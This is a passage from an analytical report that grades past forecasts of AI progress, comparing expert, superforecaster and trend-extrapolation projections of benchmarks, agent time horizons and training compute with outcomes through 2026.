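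A trend measured elsewhere in the same government would also have been a reason for caution about that forecast. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity task AI can complete unaided doubles about every eight months, which would mean a 16-fold increase from May 2025 to the end of 2027. The trend doesn't show how long a task would have to be to amount to an advanced attack, so it can't replace the NCSC's judgement. But calling such an attack "unlikely" over that period implies that even a 16-fold increase would probably not be enough for AI to carry one out unaided.

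### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The largest outside test of judgement is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered forecasting questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. There is no clear sign that any government document relied on the results, so they serve only as a comparison.

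By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. The first three are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
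| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four scores. Better language models raised all of the scores, so the four errors are not independent. Still, the superforecasters' good general record in forecasting evidently did not prevent them from underestimating AI.

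The participants were not simply cautious about technology, because they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

The *AI 2027* scenario combined trend extrapolation with war games, expert feedback and its authors' judgement. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. His testimony doesn't show that any official document adopted the forecast, so the scenario too serves only as a comparison.

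In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below the 85% predicted for the middle of the year. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The project had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of two months at most.

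In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. They had dropped older predictions, including the missed SWE-bench prediction and some compute predictions that were mostly on pace, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Their biggest error now concerned public attention. The survey they had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI, though they thought the survey was a poor measure. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into a national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

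By November, Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo's previous forecast, the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

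The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4% that AI would speed up progress that much by November. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3x to 3x, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x.

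This was the latest of several revisions. The group's forecasts had moved later during 2025. In 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, it had moved to November 2027.

Eli Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to know when to depart from a model's estimate. The group's original model predicted a superhuman programmer in December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for things the model might have missed. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected the more demanding research milestone in 2027, which makes the model's earlier date look better, though neither date has arrived.

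### Judgement and trend on the same quantity

Across all 38 settled questions in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all forecasts did much better than a typical individual and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The questions covered climate and weapons as well as AI, and many were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which partly explains the result.

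Forecasts based on judgement and extrapolated trends can be compared directly for spending on the largest AI training run. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compared the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates, which were based on past trends. The table extends both to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million to train.

| Basis | Starting figure | Annual growth | Implied cost, July 2025 | Too low by a factor of |
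|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million in 2024 | 6% to 11% | $36 million to $37 million | 13 to 14 |
| Experts | $60 million in 2024 | 6% to 20% | $62 million to $66 million | 7 to 8 |
| Epoch AI's trend | $60 million in 2023 | 34% to 91% | $108 million to $220 million | 2 to 5 |

Epoch's extrapolated trend was also too low, but by much less than the tournament forecasts. Epoch had an advantage because it published in May 2023 and used research released after the tournament closed. The cost estimates may also count different things, but that difference would hardly explain a 13-fold gap.

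The forecasters had sensible reasons for expecting a slowdown. Some pointed out that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting spending, and that large models were running short of data. Others thought that past gains in training efficiency were too fast to last. The superforecasters' range for those gains was about 1.2x to 1.6x a year, while Epoch's was 1.6x to 4.5x. Most later estimates are above the superforecasters' range, although the tournament asked about image classifiers and the later studies mostly concern language models. Cotra made a similar mistake in the biological anchors forecast by using her judgement to lower a measured rate.

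The superforecasters' answers were also hard to reconcile. When Hadshar put their figures for spending and efficiency into Epoch's model, the result was a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. That question defined transformative AI as pushing world economic growth above 15% in a year. They may have distrusted the model, but an official would have reached very different conclusions from the two numbers.

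More recent forecasts of AI test scores were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The starting figures include results for OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced after the survey opened, and a corrected revenue figure.

| Quantity | End of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
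|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

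In every row, the median forecast was more accurate than an assumption of no change, but the difference was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast missed by 7 points and assuming no change would have missed by 9. On the same test, *AI 2027*'s forecast for mid-2025 missed by 10.5 points, while assuming no change from the starting score of 72% would have missed by 2.5.

No one seems to have compared the survey's accuracy with that of a trend line, but the forecasters' explanations give some idea of how a trend line would have done. Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Extrapolation would not have made the revenue forecast accurate. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow 2x to 3x a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion from the corrected starting point.

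In January 2026 Cotra, who came third of the 421, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for AI agents' time horizon at the end of the year, somewhat above METR's long-run trend. Continuing METR's faster trend since 2023 from the last model of 2025 would have given about 37 hours by November, close to the work week that METR then reported. Her forecast was therefore more accurate than the long-run trend but less accurate than the faster one, and anyone extrapolating would have had to judge which trend to use.

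### Who gets asked

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is not a representative forecast. Its authors drew attention partly because Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had predicted the following years unusually well. When many people make predictions, some will do well by luck, and they are the ones who become known. The scenario was also faster than its authors expected. *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence but that their median dates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander described it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means they saw about a four in five chance of slower progress. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is therefore poor evidence that forecasters in general predict faster progress than occurs.

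The 2025 survey had a similar bias. Its organizers recruited people mainly through X and a newsletter about AI. Half the respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Even so, the group underestimated revenue and progress in hacking. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

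Surveying a wider group can produce inconsistent forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy institute RAND, discuss a large survey of AI researchers. The respondents' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, but they put the full automation of labor in 2116. Different wordings of the same question moved their answers by 10 to 15 years.

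## Why did some projections run too fast and others too slow?

The main reason is that in late 2024 and early 2025 developers changed how they improve AI models. The largest known training runs then grew more slowly, while the abilities of AI agents grew faster. Official projections extended long-run averages, so they were too fast for compute and too slow for agents. Slow publication made the underestimate for agents worse, but report writers already had figures that suggested faster growth. Most of the data come from Epoch AI and METR, so there are fewer independent errors than there seem to be.

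### Replacing one input with another

When an input becomes scarce or expensive, developers look for other ways to improve their models. Use of that input can then grow more slowly than projected, even though capabilities keep rising.

In a short October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues attributed recent gains mainly to post-training and to the extra compute that models use while answering, rather than to larger models. Models released in early 2024 scored under 5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields. The best score in August 2025 was about 26%.

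The same update contains evidence against this explanation. Developers published the four largest models to date, measured by training compute, in 2025, so bigger runs may have caused some of the improvement. But the largest known run, Grok 4's, did not produce the best model. Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.1 in April, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August with an eighth to a fifth of Grok 4's compute, depending on which Epoch estimate is used.

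Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that November, scored 146.1. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. But its 50% time horizon on METR's original tasks was 54 minutes, about half of Grok 4's 110. Kimi K2 Thinking had caught up on the index but not on long tasks. Distillation from larger models may also have helped it.

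Developers can't keep substituting one use of compute for another if compute of every kind becomes scarce. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled that case. They start from this relationship:

time horizon = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A measures how good the training methods are, and F converts the product into a time horizon. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that training and experiments each take a steady share of research compute. Both research compute and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive:

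growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

The growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon also takes twice as long to double. At OpenAI, compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so c, the ratio of their growth rates, is about 1.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Time horizons rose with compute roughly in line with the model, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. They did not consider the result decisive, because there were only two families and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

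They then entered OpenAI's spending plans into the model, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay would be seven years, because agents would be further from that horizon when the slowdown began. The model assumes that compute limits research, so it excludes any speedup from AI researchers without more chips.

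OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. If c is 1, the model predicts that time horizons should also have quadrupled, doubling every six months. They doubled about every four months, or grew 8x a year. Growth in total compute would therefore account for about two-thirds of the pace (ln 4 / ln 8), though OpenAI's total includes chips that serve users. With the largest known training run as the input instead, the model would have predicted almost no growth in time horizons after February 2025.

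Substitution therefore explains fairly well why agents kept improving when the largest known training runs barely grew, but not why they improved faster than before. It also does not explain why the 2022 projection about text was too early. The researchers had underestimated how much usable text existed.

### One line through two trends

If growth speeds up or slows down, a line fitted to the whole period will predict the future wrongly, and correcting it will take years of new data. Epoch AI's index shows such a change. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 on the index and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to these two from their results on the same tests.

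Epoch fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fitted a second to the record-setting reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second 14. The second also starts almost 5 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the first line's rate. Extending the first line to June 2026 gives about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

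Forecasters were more likely to make the mistake of fitting one line to all the data than to ignore reasoning models completely. Suppose an index starts at 100, rises 6 points a year for two years, and then rises 14 points a year. After year 3, an analyst fits a straight line to the four values so far and extends it.

| Year | Actual index | Line fitted to years 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.4 |
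| 1 | 106 | 106.8 |
| 2 | 112 | 115.2 |
| 3 | 126 | 123.6 |
| 4 | 140 | 132.0 |
| 5 | 154 | 140.4 |

The fitted line rises 8.4 points a year, closer to the old rate than to the new one. By year 4 it is 8 points below the actual value of 140, which it reaches 11 months late. By year 5 it is 19 months behind. Refitting the line after year 4 raises its slope to only 10 points a year, and the new projection for year 5 is still 7 points too low.

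METR's seven-month doubling time had the same weakness. It was an average over the years since 2019, most of which came before reasoning models, and agents then improved faster than that average.

The evidence that progress sped up is good but not uniform. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well they predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures (the general index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index). The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that did show it mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the current growth rate is uncertain.

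The timing is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with a 90% interval that ended that August. Epoch AI required the two lines in that analysis to meet. If scores jumped in September, lines that had to meet could fit the jump only by turning upward earlier, so the April date is weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

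Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in capability. Epoch's index assumes that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve, so a rise from 27% to 50% always counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Test designers also aim new tests at what current models can almost do, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Lewis suggests that one such distortion could explain why both the index and METR's time horizons appear to speed up in 2024.

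This is a good reason not to conclude that AI capabilities improved 2.3 times as fast. It matters less for scoring the official projection about agents, because that projection used METR's measure, and the doubling time on that measure did fall, whatever the cause.

Growth in training compute, by contrast, slowed. The compute used in the largest known run grew about 5x a year until February 2025 and hardly at all afterwards, so projections that extended a long-run average of 4x a year became too fast. Extending an average can therefore make a projection too slow if growth later speeds up, or too fast if it slows down.

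Extending only the most recent growth can also produce projections that are too high. Extending 5x annual growth from Grok-3 in February 2025 would have projected a training run of about 9 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. That is more than four times the official projection of roughly 100 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and even the official projection looks too high. In late August 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra took the lead, even Epoch's line for reasoning models was about 2.5 points above the best score, or two months ahead.

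### Old evidence in new reports

Annual reports are partly out of date when they appear. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl made this point in October 2025 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They announced shorter "Key Updates" between full editions, because important changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks. The first appeared that month.

The 2026 edition came out in February and covered evidence published before December 2025, but some of its figures were older. In one chapter, Bengio and colleagues put the 80% time horizon at 25 minutes, which was GPT-5's result from August. The longest 50% horizon they mention is 2.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released a week before the cut-off, had a 50% horizon of 4.8 hours on METR's original tasks.

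A projection from old evidence can still be right if the trend holds and the starting date is clear. An analyst can extrapolate from August 2025, for example. But the edition describes what agents can do "now", and a reader who started the seven-month trend in February 2026 would have expected each later milestone up to six months later than the trend implied. This error is in addition to the error in the trend itself.

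A shorter delay would probably not have corrected the trend, because the writers already had evidence of faster growth. An October article by Bengio and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon had risen from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, which means it doubled about every 4.4 months. The Key Update reported a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours in about a year, which gives almost the same doubling time. Four months later, the 2026 edition still based its projections on a doubling time of seven months. Each calculation uses only two uncertain measurements, so the writers had reason to trust the longer-term trend, but they could have given both rates.

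Delay does not explain the error for compute. The January 2025 edition came out just before Grok-3, when the largest runs were ahead of the projected pace, so newer data would only have made its projection look safer. The 2026 edition raised the assumed growth rate to 5x a year, even though its writers knew that GPT-5 had probably used less compute than its predecessor.

### Did the 2026 edition check the earlier numbers?

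In a section on updates, Bengio and colleagues judged that developments had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress described in the January 2025 edition. They cited more capable and cheaper systems, better agents, wider use of reasoning methods, and plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. They did not compare any of that edition's numerical projections with outcomes.

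The compute projection could have been checked against the largest known training runs. At 4x a year from GPT-4's release, the largest run would have reached about 43 times GPT-4's compute by December 2025. Grok 4 was at 24 times, or five months behind. Measured from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the gap was four months. "Largely consistent" was a fair description of a gap that size, especially given the uncertainty in the estimates, but it left out that the largest known run had been behind schedule and hardly growing since February. Plans to buy more chips did not show that any single run would grow.

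Another figure suggests nobody recalculated the old projections. The 2026 edition says existing growth rates imply a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 by 2030, the same increase the January 2025 edition projected. At the new edition's rate of 5x a year, compute would reach that level around the end of 2028.

### Counting independent misses

Suppose five projections all miss in the same direction. If each was equally likely to be too fast or too slow, and their errors were independent, the probability of this happening by chance is:

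2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16, or about 6%

The factor of 2 accounts for both possibilities, that all five are too fast or all five too slow. A 6% probability would be suggestive evidence of a common bias if the projections in this field were independent, but several share the same data. The official compute projections and both forecasts of how many models would exceed the legal thresholds used Epoch AI's database of models. Kwa and colleagues' projection, the official projection based on it, and Cotra's forecast for 2026 all used METR's tasks.

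If one of the five projections were of compute, one of model counts, two of time horizons and one of text, there might be only three independent cases. Chance alone would put all three on the same side 25% of the time. If there were only two independent cases, it would put both on the same side 50% of the time. Projections from the same source can still have separate errors, so the right figure for this example is probably between 6%, the figure for five independent cases, and 25%.

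The outcomes also share sources. If a developer has secretly trained a model much larger than Grok 4, then Epoch's estimate of the largest run and the count of models above 10^26 FLOP are both too low, which would make two projections look too fast. Shared sources can also make agreement between studies misleading. Whitfill and colleagues combined METR's time horizons with Epoch's spending estimates, and Epoch used METR's data for one of the three measures that sped up, so neither study's results independently confirm the data it borrowed.

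Officials' choice of which figures to quote also contributed to both errors. For both compute and agents, they chose a long-run growth rate over a different rate from the same research. The ten-month doubling time for very large models would have come close to the known outcome for compute, and METR's more recent trends would have been much more accurate for agents. The choice made the compute projection too fast and the agent projection too slow, so it is poor evidence that officials were trying to sound alarming or reassuring.

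A different bias could arise because people are more likely to notice a trend after a period of unusually fast growth. Growth may then return to normal just as officials begin to cite the trend. Training compute fits that pattern, but METR's time horizons do not, because they began to double faster around the time METR's chart became famous.
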